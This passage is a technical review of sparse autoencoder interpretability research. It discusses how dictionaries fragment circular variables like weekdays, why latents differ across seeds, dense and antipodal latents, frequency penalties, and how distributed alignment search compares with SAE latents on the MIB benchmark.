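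Restricted R² rose as they allowed more latents and levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the embedding dimension. They conclude that current SAEs dilute these variables. The conclusion is plausible, but non-negative activations inflate the number of latents by requiring some extra ones for any centred shape. The number may also be inflated in Llama because, unlike in the benchmark, nobody knows a variable's true contribution to the activation. The Wikipedia texts, for example, differ in far more than length, so latents for their other properties may count towards the total. The curve is an average over variables and SAE types, so it is hard to tell how much of the excess comes from cases like this.

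In plots of individual latents, each of the top ten in an SAE has a smooth response that covers only some of the years. Most SAEs have latents for the ones digit, active once every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. A latent for years ending in 3 responds to years a decade apart, such as 1913 and 1923, so it doesn't detect a single stretch of the curve. It fits better with the number helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark, in which one circle has a period of 10.

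Dividing years into a decade and a ones digit may be correct. Over whole decades, the ones digit is independent of the decade. If Llama stores them in different directions, the year is a separable feature in the sense of Engels and colleagues, and a good dictionary should represent the two parts separately. Only further division of each part would then count as fragmentation.

For weekdays, Bhalla and colleagues sampled points from the space of the first three principal components, encoded each point with an SAE and coloured it by its most active latent. Each day had its own region. The borders depended on the SAE type, with TopK separating the points by angle and L1 separating them along straight lines. This fits the argument in *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) that each type of SAE builds in assumptions about how networks encode concepts, and that these assumptions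 limit what it can detect. But colouring by the most active latent always produces separate regions, even if many latents overlap at every point, so the weekday plot can't be used to distinguish shattering from dilution.

### Splitting and absorption

A group of related latents isn't necessarily a fragmented variable, because splitting and absorption can also produce one when every feature is a single direction. In splitting, a small dictionary has one latent for a category such as punctuation, while a larger dictionary has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. In absorption, which Chanin and colleagues studied in *A is for Absorption* (2024), a specific latent such as "short" fires in place of a general one such as "starts with S".

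The forum post *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* sorts the latents of a larger SAE into those that add new information and those that represent more sparsely what the smaller SAE already contained. New punctuation latents and new latents on a circle both belong to the second kind, so enlarging the dictionary doesn't distinguish them.

Three measurements can separate them for one group of latents and a set of labelled inputs. An example of such a group is seven latents, each most active on one weekday.

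The first measure is the number of dimensions, estimated by the stable rank of the group's average reconstructions for the seven days. Stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any one direction. It is 2 if the days lie evenly spaced on a flat circle, and 6 if they are unrelated categories with perpendicular directions of equal length. A value well below the number of latents is evidence of fragmentation.

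The next test is whether the latents overlap in calendar order. If the days lie on a circle, each latent should also respond to inputs between its own day and the next, so "very late on Monday" should activate the latents for both Monday and Tuesday. There would be no reason to expect this overlap if the days were separate categories. Without testing such in-between inputs, one can't tell whether the variable is continuous.

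To test for absorption, one can train a linear probe for a general property, such as "is a weekday", and find the latent that best matches the probe. The Monday latent has absorbed part of this general latent if the general latent does not activate on Mondays, the probe still classifies them as weekdays, and the Monday latent's direction has a positive component along the probe's.

The answers can overlap. If GPT-2's weekdays form a cone, a latent for "any weekday" could follow the axis while other latents divide the circle around it, and one of these others could absorb part of the general latent. Restricted R² only partly addresses the first of the three measurements and doesn't address the other two.

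### Different seeds, different latents

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling explains several known weaknesses of SAEs, including why dictionaries differ between training runs. If many sets of directions can reconstruct the same circle, two SAEs trained from different random seeds may learn different sets.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of latents were shared across seeds in an SAE with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. Insufficient training explains some of this difference. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of latents that closely matched the reference rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million, while reconstruction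 came close to the reference much earlier. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* also reports that reconstruction converges before latents match across seeds.

More training doesn't remove the problem, though. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 with different seeds. They counted a latent as recurring in another SAE if some decoder direction there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. They call a latent unstable if it recurs in at most 5% of the other SAEs, and stable if it recurs in at least 95%. The unstable share levelled off at about 8% even after 10 billion training tokens. It also depends on the type of SAE:

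| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

Gerasimov and colleagues favour an explanation similar to that of Bhalla and colleagues. The unstable latents of one SAE span much the same subspace as those of another, even though the individual directions differ. In a test with artificial data, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 80 features in general directions and 20 more in a single plane. Latents for the 80 recurred almost every time, while latents for the 20 in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time.

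But the subspace they found in GPT-2 is very large. The unstable latents have an effective rank of 59–65% of the model's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500. This is lower than the 80% for stable latents, but far more than the two dimensions of a plane. The labels of unstable latents don't suggest curved variables either. They tend to describe word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, and 38.9% of them contain the word "substring", compared with 11.3% for stable latents.

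The matching rule would also make a tiled circle look perfectly stable. If an SAE has four or more latents evenly spaced around a circle, every direction in the plane lies within 45 degrees of one of them and so has a cosine similarity of at least 0.707 with it. A second SAE's latents could therefore be rotated by any angle and all still count as recurring. This might help explain why L1 SAEs, whose penalty favours tiling, are so stable in the table. It also means that the unstable latents must have another source, such as features with more dimensions, where neighbouring latents can be further apart.

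Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m with three seeds and measured how close each latent's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded latents recurred more often across seeds, as one would expect from this geometry. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose directions. Crowding alone ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency.

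Lim and colleagues then checked whether crowded latents recur only because some direction is always nearby. Matching latents from different seeds were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, and agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. The second-best match had almost no correlation with the original latent. They take this as evidence against the shared-subspace explanation. It is good evidence that *stable* latents are more than arbitrary directions in a shared subspace, but the check left out unstable latents, which are the ones that explanation is meant to cover. All their SAEs were trained on the data in the same order, which probably made them more alike.

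The nearest neighbours within one dictionary were almost uncorrelated too. Latents that overlap heavily, as in dilution, should often be active together, so the typical crowded latent in Pythia-70m looks more like a piece of a shattered variable or a split category than a result of dilution.

Measurements thus show that dictionaries differ between seeds, but the idea that multidimensional variables cause the difference is still a hypothesis. A direct test would take variables with a known shape, such as weekdays and years, and check whether their latents recur across seeds less often than equally common one-dimensional latents.

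### Steering and labels

Researchers often try to steer a model by adding a latent's direction to its activations. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this works badly on a curve, because it pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it. If an activation encodes Monday on a circle of radius 1, adding the direction for Thursday with strength 1 mostly cancels it, because the two vectors are 154 degrees apart. The sum has a length of 0.45 and points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. With strength 2, the sum points nearer to Thursday than to any other day but is 18% too long. Removing the Monday component at the same time solves the problem, as Engels and colleagues effectively did by replacing the whole point.

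There is evidence that SAE latents steer poorly in general. Bhalla and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which even simple baselines steered better. In their own interventions, they moved activations between the averages for different values of a variable. They didn't compare this with adding a single latent, so they haven't measured how much of the poor steering comes from curvature. Latents for features that lie along a single direction can also steer poorly, for reasons such as absorption or the wrong steering strength.

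Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* makes a more doubtful claim about labels. It warns that someone who inspects one direction at a time will miss its meaning or invent a false one. In its example, one latent on the temperature curve has the label "Cold weather and its effects", and another, at the opposite end, has a label about extreme heat. These labels are correct, but they don't show that the two latents belong to one scale.

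Measurements do show that automatic labels can mislead, but for a different reason. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents recurred across seeds, yet automatic labels could still score highly at predicting where a latent would be active. A good label score therefore doesn't prove that a latent reflects something the model has learned, whether the latent lies on a curve or represents a single direction.

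### What reconstruction preserves

Bhalla and colleagues don't regard fragmentation as a reason to abandon SAEs. If the reconstruction is good, they argue, the latents together must preserve the geometry of the activations, and only its organization is lost. The argument follows from the triangle inequality. If x̂ and ŷ differ from x and y by at most e each, then

| ‖x̂ − ŷ‖ − ‖x − y‖ | ≤ 2e

so no distance changes by more than 2e. Goodfire likewise considers SAEs useful as long as people know their limits.

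The guarantee is weaker at the accuracy of real SAEs. An SAE that explains 85% of the variance has a typical error of about 39% (√0.15) of an activation's typical distance from the mean. Neighbouring values on a curve can be much closer together than that. The 85% is also an average over all tokens and directions, so an SAE could lose the weekday circle entirely without lowering it much.

Direct evidence for particular variables is better. The ten latents for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku reproduce the curve with only slight kinks. Bhalla and colleagues also compared different types of SAE and found that the decoder directions matched poorly, but activations on points from a known shape had a very similar structure in all of them. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, compared clusters of activations before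 and after encoding in three models. On a scale where 0 means an identical arrangement, the clusters for weekdays differed by 0.15 to 0.30 and those for months by 0.40 to 0.61. The researchers had first compressed both sets of vectors with a method that distorts distances, so these numbers are only rough evidence that the arrangement partly survives.

The dictionary doesn't record which latents belong to the same variable. The latents for cold and hot weather are separate entries among tens of thousands, and their decoder directions needn't be similar. A researcher with temperature labels can find the group by checking which latents respond to temperature. Without labels, the researcher has to infer the group from how the latents activate across many inputs.

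## Latents that are active on most tokens

Output entropy measures a language model's uncertainty about the next token by how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible tokens. It has a value at every token, as does position in the text. If a network encodes such a variable, the encoding is always active. Unlike a circle, the encoding may fit the assumption that features are single directions, but it violates the assumption that a feature's strength is zero most of the time.

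In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues studied dense latents, which they define as latents active on more than 10% of tokens. Most of their analysis uses the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, which are JumpReLU SAEs with about 16,000 latents per layer. They also trained TopK SAEs on Gemma and GPT-2 for comparison. Their figures for the last layer of Gemma imply about 105 dense latents. These are only 0.6% of the dictionary, but on average at least ten of them are active on each token.

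Density depends on the text as well as the latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) looks for latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens in text from a single language. A latent for Finnish grammar could be dense in Finnish text but nearly always off in a mostly English dataset.

### Two latents for one line

Suppose a direction v encodes a signed value t, so that the activation contains t·v. A latent can't be negative, so an SAE uses two latents to represent t. Latent A has v as both its encoder and decoder direction, and latent B has −v for both.

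| Value | Latent A | Latent B | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = +2 | ReLU(2) = 2 | ReLU(−2) = 0 | 2·v = 2v |
| t = −2 | ReLU(−2) = 0 | ReLU(2) = 2 | 2·(−v) = −2v |

With latent A alone, the reconstruction for t = −2 would be zero. A single latent could reconstruct both values if the SAE shifted the line, for example with a constant b_dec of −3v and an activation of t + 3. But this latent would be active on almost every token, while both latents of a pair can be inactive when t is close to zero. The pair also has a lower L1 penalty, which is 2 for both t = 2 and t = −2, compared with an average of 3 for the single latent.

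Sun, Stolfo and colleagues call such latents antipodal. For latent i, with encoder direction eᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ, they calculate the score

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)·cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

which is close to 1 if some other latent points the opposite way in both respects. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but they checked that scores this high occurred only when both cosines were near −1. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The trend was the same in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and in both models.

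*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* had already described opposing latents in GPT-2 small, but interpreted them as "symptoms of optimization failure". The rarer latent of each pair seemed uninterpretable, and the paper conjectured that it cancels spurious activations of the denser one, which would require both to be active at once. An earlier workshop paper by part of Sun and Stolfo's team, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that most dense latents are never active together with their opposites. This supports the signed-line interpretation and contradicts the conjecture, at least for the SAEs in that study.

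### Removing the dense subspace

An SAE might produce dense latents whatever activations it receives. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B:

1. Train a TopK SAE and find the subspace that its dense latents span.
2. Remove that subspace from every activation, which leaves x − Px, where P is the projection onto it.
3. Train a new SAE on what remains.
4. As a control, do the same with the subspace of an equal number of latents that are not dense.

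With the dense subspace gone, the new SAE learned almost no dense latents, while the control SAE learned many more. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't remove dense latents, since their number stopped changing within about the first 100,000 steps.

So dense latents come from something in the activations. If training always produced some dense latents, it would have done so again in step 3. But the experiment doesn't show that each dense latent corresponds to one of the model's variables. A subspace where many rare features overlap is also active on most tokens, and removing it would have the same effect. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of this kind. The control matched the number of latents but not the amount of variance removed, so some of the difference could come from how much variance the dense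 directions carry.

The workshop paper also reports that SAEs trained from different seeds agree on the dense subspace but not on the latents within it. This is easy to explain when two variables are active on every token, because any two independent directions in their plane reconstruct them equally well, and sparsity gives little reason to prefer the model's own directions. We can therefore learn about the model from the subspace, but the SAE's choice of axes within it may be an accident of training.

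### What dense latents encode

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B with automatic tests.

| Class | Test | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation beyond ±0.4 with the distance from the start of the context, paragraph or sentence | Context position in all layers, the others mostly before layer 10 |
| Meaningful words | Activity is predictable from whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb (AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance) | Early layers |
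| Context binding | When steering changes the topic of the generated text, over 75% of the changes go in the intended direction | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Over 20% of the encoder vector lies in ten directions with little direct effect on the output | Last layers |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes or suppresses most start with the same character | Dense only in the last layer |
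| First principal component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the component | One antipodal pair, found consistently |

The best evidence concerns entropy. The network's last matrix, the unembedding, turns an activation into scores for the next token, and some directions in the activation have almost no effect on this calculation. The network can still use these directions to control its confidence, because it divides the activation by its overall size before applying the unembedding. If the part that affects the scores has length 3 and the other part has length 4, the total length is 5, so the second part shrinks the scores to 60% of what they would otherwise be. Smaller differences between scores mean higher entropy. When Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed one pair of latents that use these directions, called nullspace latents, entropy fell, as this mechanism predicts. It fell much less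 when they held the normalization fixed. This intervention tests the mechanism as well as the correlation. But it covers only a few latents, and others in the class had hardly any effect, although nullspace latents make up 40% of the dense latents in layer 25.

The alphabet latents make up another 20% of that layer. One that promotes or suppresses words starting with R is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of its 100 most affected tokens start with that letter. This evidence comes directly from the decoder weights, so it is solid for the latents' effect on the output. However, only 21 of the 114 alphabet latents are dense. The rest include narrower ones, such as a latent for "Br" that is active on 0.6% of tokens, so this class looks partly like ordinary feature splitting.

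The evidence that some latents track position is correlational and comes from 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens. It is more convincing because latents that track position in a paragraph are unaffected by line breaks inserted only for formatting. But a rank correlation detects a steady rise or fall, so it can't show that position lies on a line. It would also detect one direction through a curve, such as the helix that GPT-2's position vectors form.

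The part-of-speech latents fit their label only moderately, with an AUC of about 0.8 for many of them. No single part of speech fit as well as the broad group of "meaningful" words.

Context-binding latents are the most surprising class and have the weakest evidence. They are active on long stretches of text, and their apparent meaning changes from one text to the next. In one text, an antipodal pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and used a second language model to judge which latent's examples the new text resembled. The result was undecided in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53–80% when they came from other texts. This contrast is limited evidence, because a continuation of a text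 about a casino will resemble other passages about the casino whatever the latent encodes. The direction of the changes is better evidence. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the changes were in the intended direction.

The share of dense latents was stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rose in the last two layers. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues also compared the dense subspaces of different layers, using latents active on more than 20% of tokens. The subspaces were similar within layers 0–4 and within layers 10–22, and changed again near the output. Dense latents therefore follow the text's structure in early layers, its content in the middle layers and the next token in the final layers. Even with these loose tests, the researchers explained less than half of the dense latents.

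Chen and Batson at Anthropic could interpret a larger share of the dense features in a different kind of dictionary, though their sample was much smaller. They examined the ten densest features of a cross-layer transcoder, which reconstructs what the MLPs compute instead of the activations themselves, and found plausible interpretations for six, mostly concerning grammar and tokenization. Because the transcoder had 30 million features, they would have expected splitting to break up such general features. They found no antipodal pairs, but there was no reason to expect any, because a transcoder feature represents a step of computation and need not have an opposite.

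### When one direction dominates

The pair that follows the first principal component has no obvious meaning. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) study this component in ten models and attribute its size to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates. The component accounts for 70% of the variance in Gemma-2-9B and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Gemma-2-2B, their TopK SAEs learned two latents closely aligned with the component, and both appeared in every run. This is consistent with the antipodal pair that Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found.

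But every dictionary also contained between 38 and 106 partly aligned latents, of which at most 2.6% recurred with another seed. TopK allows this because several directions can add up to the component while their other parts cancel. For example, two directions at 60 degrees to the component, on opposite sides, exactly reconstruct a vector of length 1 along it if each has activation 1. This uses two active latents instead of one, but TopK doesn't penalize the extra latent as long as the total number of active latents stays within k.

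An L1 penalty discourages encodings in which two latents' activations add up to 2 instead of 1. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2, the share of its 50 most important latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction. So although L1 favours splitting a circle, it makes the latents for a line more reproducible. It did not reduce the line to one or two latents, and the number of partly aligned latents rose from 65 to 1,307.

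These results limit how far the Gemma findings generalize. They also show that a direction can have a huge variance without being dense. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text reduces the component's share of variance from 97% to 3%, and the latents that reconstruct the component are active almost only on the first token.

### Penalizing frequency

Many researchers have treated dense latents as a defect. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs, found that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents active on more than 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs, an older type with an L1 penalty. These latents tended to be harder to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues trained one dictionary on the activations of two models and found that features exclusive to one model tended to be dense and to respond to several unrelated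 things.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind traced the problem to the penalty on the number of active latents. If latent i is active on a share pᵢ of tokens, the average penalty is

λ(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …)

so one latent active on half of all tokens costs as much as fifty latents active on 1% each. They added a term that grows with the square of the frequency. Up to the choice of constants, the new penalty for each latent is

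λ·pᵢ(1 + pᵢ/p₀)

where p₀ sets the frequency above which the extra term dominates.

On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, this penalty removed nearly all latents active on more than 10% of tokens and changed the rest of the frequency distribution little. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard penalty but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. Automatic interpretability scores showed no clear pattern when each latent counted equally, but they tended to improve when Smith and colleagues weighted latents by frequency. The weighted score is the fairer measure because a latent that is hard to interpret matters more if it is active on half of all tokens.

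The method may only hide the problem. With p₀ = 0.1, a latent active on half of all tokens incurs a penalty of 3λ. Ten latents that divide those tokens, each active on 5%, incur a total of 0.75λ, whereas the standard penalty is 0.5λ in both cases. The new term therefore rewards the SAE for splitting a dense latent even if the split doesn't improve reconstruction. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objected that dense latents could be axes of a dense or multidimensional subspace, in which case splitting them would improve the scores but make the dictionary less faithful to the model. The reply was that this was "pretty plausible". Smith and colleagues had already raised the same doubt, and they had not tested the SAEs on tasks such as steering.

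Google DeepMind nevertheless used a frequency penalty in every dictionary in its collection for the Gemma 3 models, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, report that an aggressive version eliminated all latents active on more than 10% of tokens. They don't report what happened to the signals those latents would have carried. Output entropy is probably split across several latents in these dictionaries, if they capture it at all.

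Some methods keep dense variables instead. The forum post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* argues that absorption fragments general latents in ordinary SAEs, so Matryoshka SAEs should have more meaningful dense latents, and gives a noisy latent for prepositions as an example. Delisle and Tan remove the first principal component before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the models where the component dominates, this raised the recurrence of the 50 most important latents to between 73% and 99.5%. At the same sparsity, it also reduced the damage from putting the reconstruction into the model by up to 44%. The method works only for directions known beforehand.

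### Density and dimension together

A variable can be rare or dense whether it needs one dimension or several.

| | Rare | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension | A particular landmark, such as the Golden Gate Bridge | Output entropy |
| Several dimensions | Day of the week | Characters since the last line break |

A sparse autoencoder can represent the landmark well with one latent that stays off elsewhere. Output entropy needs two latents, which preserve the variable but use up part of the sparsity limit on most tokens. The standard penalties work acceptably for output entropy, but a frequency penalty works badly. The weekday is rarely present, so it uses little of the sparsity limit overall, but the penalty can split its circle across several latents.

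Claude 3.5 Haiku uses six dimensions to represent the character count on nearly every token of wrapped text, so the variable is both multidimensional and dense. Six latents acting as coordinates would be active on nearly all of these tokens and incur a high sparsity penalty. Gurnee and colleagues' dictionary instead uses ten latents, with two or three active at a time, so each is active on 20–30% of these tokens on average. If it used forty narrower latents, still with two or three active at a time, each would be active on less than 10% and none would count as dense, although the variable would still be present on every token. Counting dense latents can therefore miss dense variables, especially multidimensional ones in dictionaries trained with a frequency penalty.

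## What a learned subspace captures that selected latents do not

A dictionary can contain every part of a variable's encoding without showing which latents belong together. A researcher who has labels for the variable can instead learn the subspace directly. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this by training a projection until swapping the subspace between two prompts changes the answer as an explicit algorithm predicts.

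### How DAS finds a subspace

For the weekday task, DAS works as follows.

1. Write down an algorithm with a named variable, here the day in the prompt.
2. Build pairs of base and source prompts, each with the answer that the algorithm gives when only the day comes from the source.
3. Choose a layer, a token and a number of dimensions k. Start with a random matrix R whose k columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another.
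4. Patch the base activation using the projection P = RRᵀ, which copies k rotated coordinates from the source and leaves the rest alone.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent so that the predicted answers become more likely. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Measure the interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* shows why the rotation matters with a tiny network that checks whether two inputs are both 1. The network rotates the inputs by 20 degrees to get two neurons, and outputs "true" if the neurons sum to more than 1.8. For the inputs (0, 1), the neurons are −0.34 and 0.94. Replacing the first neuron with its value from a run on (1, 1), which is 0.60, should act like changing the first input to 1, but the sum is only 1.54 and the output stays false. Rotating the neurons back by 20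 degrees gives coordinates that each match one input. Swapping the first of these coordinates and then rotating forward again produces exactly the neurons for (1, 1), which sum to 1.88.

A subspace can reach high accuracy without holding the variable in the form the algorithm assumes. The same paper fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word. DAS found a subspace with 100% accuracy for the variable "the first word implies the second" (for example, "dog" implies "mammal"). But the subspace could be split into representations of the two words, so the model had stored the words there and not their relation.

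The number of dimensions k is a free choice in DAS, and trying every value is expensive. *Interpretability at Scale* therefore introduced Boundless DAS, which rotates the whole activation and learns where in the list of rotated coordinates the variable begins and ends. It swaps coordinate i with the weight

sigmoid((i − b₁)/β) · sigmoid((b₂ − i)/β)

where sigmoid is a smooth step from 0 to 1 and b₁ and b₂ are learned boundaries. Training gradually lowers β, so the weights approach 0 or 1, and b₂ − b₁ becomes the number of dimensions. The objective is still the match with the predicted answers, so the k it settles on works but need not be the smallest that would.

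The paper tested Boundless DAS on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, using the task of deciding whether a price lies between two bounds. Alpaca answers correctly 85% of the time. An algorithm that checks the lower bound, and another that checks both bounds separately, each predicted the results of at least 85% of the swaps at the best positions. Two rival algorithms, which store the midpoint or the whole interval, reached about 72%, compared with about 60% for a random rotation. The variables in the successful algorithms are true or false, so one direction could encode each of them, and the result isn't evidence about circular encodings.

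### Seven days, two dimensions

The difference between a subspace and a selection of latents is easiest to calculate for an ideal case in which the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle in a plane and later layers read off the day whose direction is nearest. There are 42 ways to change one day into another. If R spans the plane, the swap copies the source's point exactly, so all 42 changes work. The same should hold for the plane that Engels and colleagues fitted with their circular probe.

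Now suppose that an SAE has one latent for each day, with its decoder direction at that day's point. Swapping selected latents gives the activation

x_base + Σ mᵢ·(zᵢ(source) − zᵢ(base))·dᵢ

where mᵢ is 1 for selected latents and 0 for the others. If the researcher selects only the latents for Monday and Tuesday, the 42 changes turn out like this:

- Two work, from Monday to Tuesday and back.
- In ten, the base is Monday or Tuesday and the source is another day. The old latent switches off and no other replaces it, so the point lands at the centre of the circle.
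- In another ten, the source is Monday or Tuesday and the base is another day. The old day stays, and the result is the sum of two days. Changing Wednesday to Monday gives a point in the direction of Tuesday.
- In the remaining 20, nothing happens.

If n of the seven latents are selected, n(n − 1) of the 42 changes work. The table compares this with the result for a learned subspace of n dimensions. A single learned dimension can move a point only along one line in the plane, which is enough for about a third of the changes if the line is well chosen.

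| n | Subspace of n dimensions | n day latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About a third | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 5% |
| 3 | 100% | 14% |
| 4 | 100% | 29% |
| 5 | 100% | 48% |
| 6 | 100% | 71% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% |

Selecting the Monday and Tuesday latents fails because it uses their activations as coordinates, and both latents are zero on the other five days. Their decoder directions already span the plane, so projecting the model's activations for two inputs onto that span and swapping the projections would move any day to any other. If several overlapping latents share each day, selecting only some of them moves the point only part of the way to the target day.

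### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared DAS with SAE latents on real models. One half of their benchmark asks how well a method can locate a named variable in a model's activations. It uses five tasks:

- Multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, where the prompt contains the answer. The variables are the position of the right answer among the four choices and the letter in front of it.
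- School science questions from the easy part of a collection called ARC, with the same two variables.
- Addition of two-digit numbers, where the variable is whether the ones digits produce a carry.
- Facts about cities from an earlier benchmark, RAVEL, where the variables are the city's continent, country and language.
- Sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should end with "Mary". The variables are the position and identity of the repeated name.

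The models are Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with Qwen 2.5 0.5B added for the colour questions and GPT-2 small for the sentences about names. The benchmark keeps only prompts that the model gets right.

Swaps can separate the correct answer's position from its letter if both differ between the prompts. Suppose the base prompt's choices are labeled A to D and the fourth is correct, while the source prompt's choices are labeled P to S and the second is correct. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer B, and swapping in the source's letter should make it answer Q.

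DAS learns its directions from such pairs. For the other methods, Mueller and colleagues fix the units beforehand and learn only which ones to swap. Gradient descent trains a number between 0 and 1 for each unit, using the same kind of predicted answers, while a falling temperature pushes these numbers towards 0 or 1. The units are raw neurons (the coordinates of the activation), principal components, or latents from two public collections of SAEs, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Training doesn't penalize selecting more units, so any number can be swapped. As a baseline, Mueller and colleagues also swap the whole vector.

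The table gives the percentage of swaps with the predicted answer, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | Model | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, colour questions | Gemma | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| | Llama | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Position, science questions | Gemma | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
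| | Llama | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Letter, colour questions | Gemma | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| | Llama | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Letter, science questions | Gemma | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| | Llama | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Carry | Gemma | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
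| | Llama | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Continent | Gemma | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| | Llama | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country | Gemma | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| | Llama | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Language | Gemma | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
| | Llama | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

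DAS has the best average everywhere except for the carry in Gemma, where every method is at chance. SAE latents do no better than raw neurons. The benchmark has no SAE result for the sentences about names, and it measures squared error on them instead. DAS has the lowest error, at 2.20 for position and 2.08 for identity, though a mask on neurons comes close for position, at 2.22.

Some of the scores are less impressive than they look, because a method that changes nothing also gets points. Half the city prompts ask about an attribute other than the one swapped, so the answer should stay the same. The scores for answer position average over three kinds of pairs. In one kind, only the letters differ, so the model should again keep its answer.

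The gap between DAS and SAE latents is widest for the position of the answer. At the best layer, it's 17 to 28 points for position, 7 to 13 for the city attributes and 1 to 7 for the letter. Position has four ordered values, which might well lie on a curve. If a dictionary had split that curve, we would expect a gap like this.

### Other explanations for the gap

DAS can learn any direction from the labels, while the masks can only select from fixed units. Mueller and colleagues therefore find it unsurprising that DAS performs best, and treat it as an upper reference for methods without labels. The masks on neurons and principal components help to measure this advantage because they have the same restriction as the mask on SAE latents. For answer position in Llama on the science questions, they reach 82% and 83%, compared with 84% for DAS and 67% for SAE latents. So at the best layer in this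 case, learning the directions gains almost nothing over selecting neurons, and nearly all of the latents' deficit is specific to the SAE. On the colour questions, however, the neuron mask trails DAS by 9 points in Gemma and 18 in Llama.

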